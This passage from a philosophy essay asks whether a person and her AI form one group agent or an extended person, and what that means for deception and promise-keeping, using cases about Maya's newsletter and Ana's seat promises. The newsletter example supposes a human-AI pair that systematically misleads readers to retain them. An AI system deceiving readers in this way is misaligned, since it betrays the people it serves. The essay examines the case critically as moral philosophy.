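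If the newsletter is a group agent, an interpreter of the kind Brouwer and colleagues describe might say that it misleads its readers in order to keep them. That would make it a deceiver even though neither of its members is one. A sceptic could reply that Maya was careless and should have read her own newsletter. She should have, but carelessness doesn't describe well what the newsletter has been doing to its readers, which is systematic and serves one of its aims. This difference between the newsletter's wrong and Maya's lasts only until she notices the pattern, because she is complicit if she carries on after that.

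### Whether the pair's permissions help Ana

Treating the pair as one agent is therefore stricter when the pair could have kept everyone's promises, and when its members' innocent acts add up to a policy of deception. It may be more permissive when the pair can prevent several of its own violations by committing another. It makes no difference when Ana knowingly joins a deception, or in most cases of killing.

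The laxer results help Ana less than they seem to, because binding the pair removes none of her own duties. If the patient needs somewhere to lie down, the pair should give up seat 1A, but if Ana gave Ruth her own word, she still has reason to keep the seat for her. Her position is then much like that of the parent in Dietz's rescue party. If she promised the seat only on the desk's behalf, she has no promise of her own to keep, and Ruth may lose the seat for the sake of two people Ana has never dealt with.

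An extended person has more freedom. If the AI is part of Ana, all three promises are hers. She is then in Joe's position and may break her promise to Ruth to keep the ones to Sam and Tess. Oddly, she could gain this permission just by becoming more closely integrated with her software. But she would also have to keep every promise the AI had made for her.
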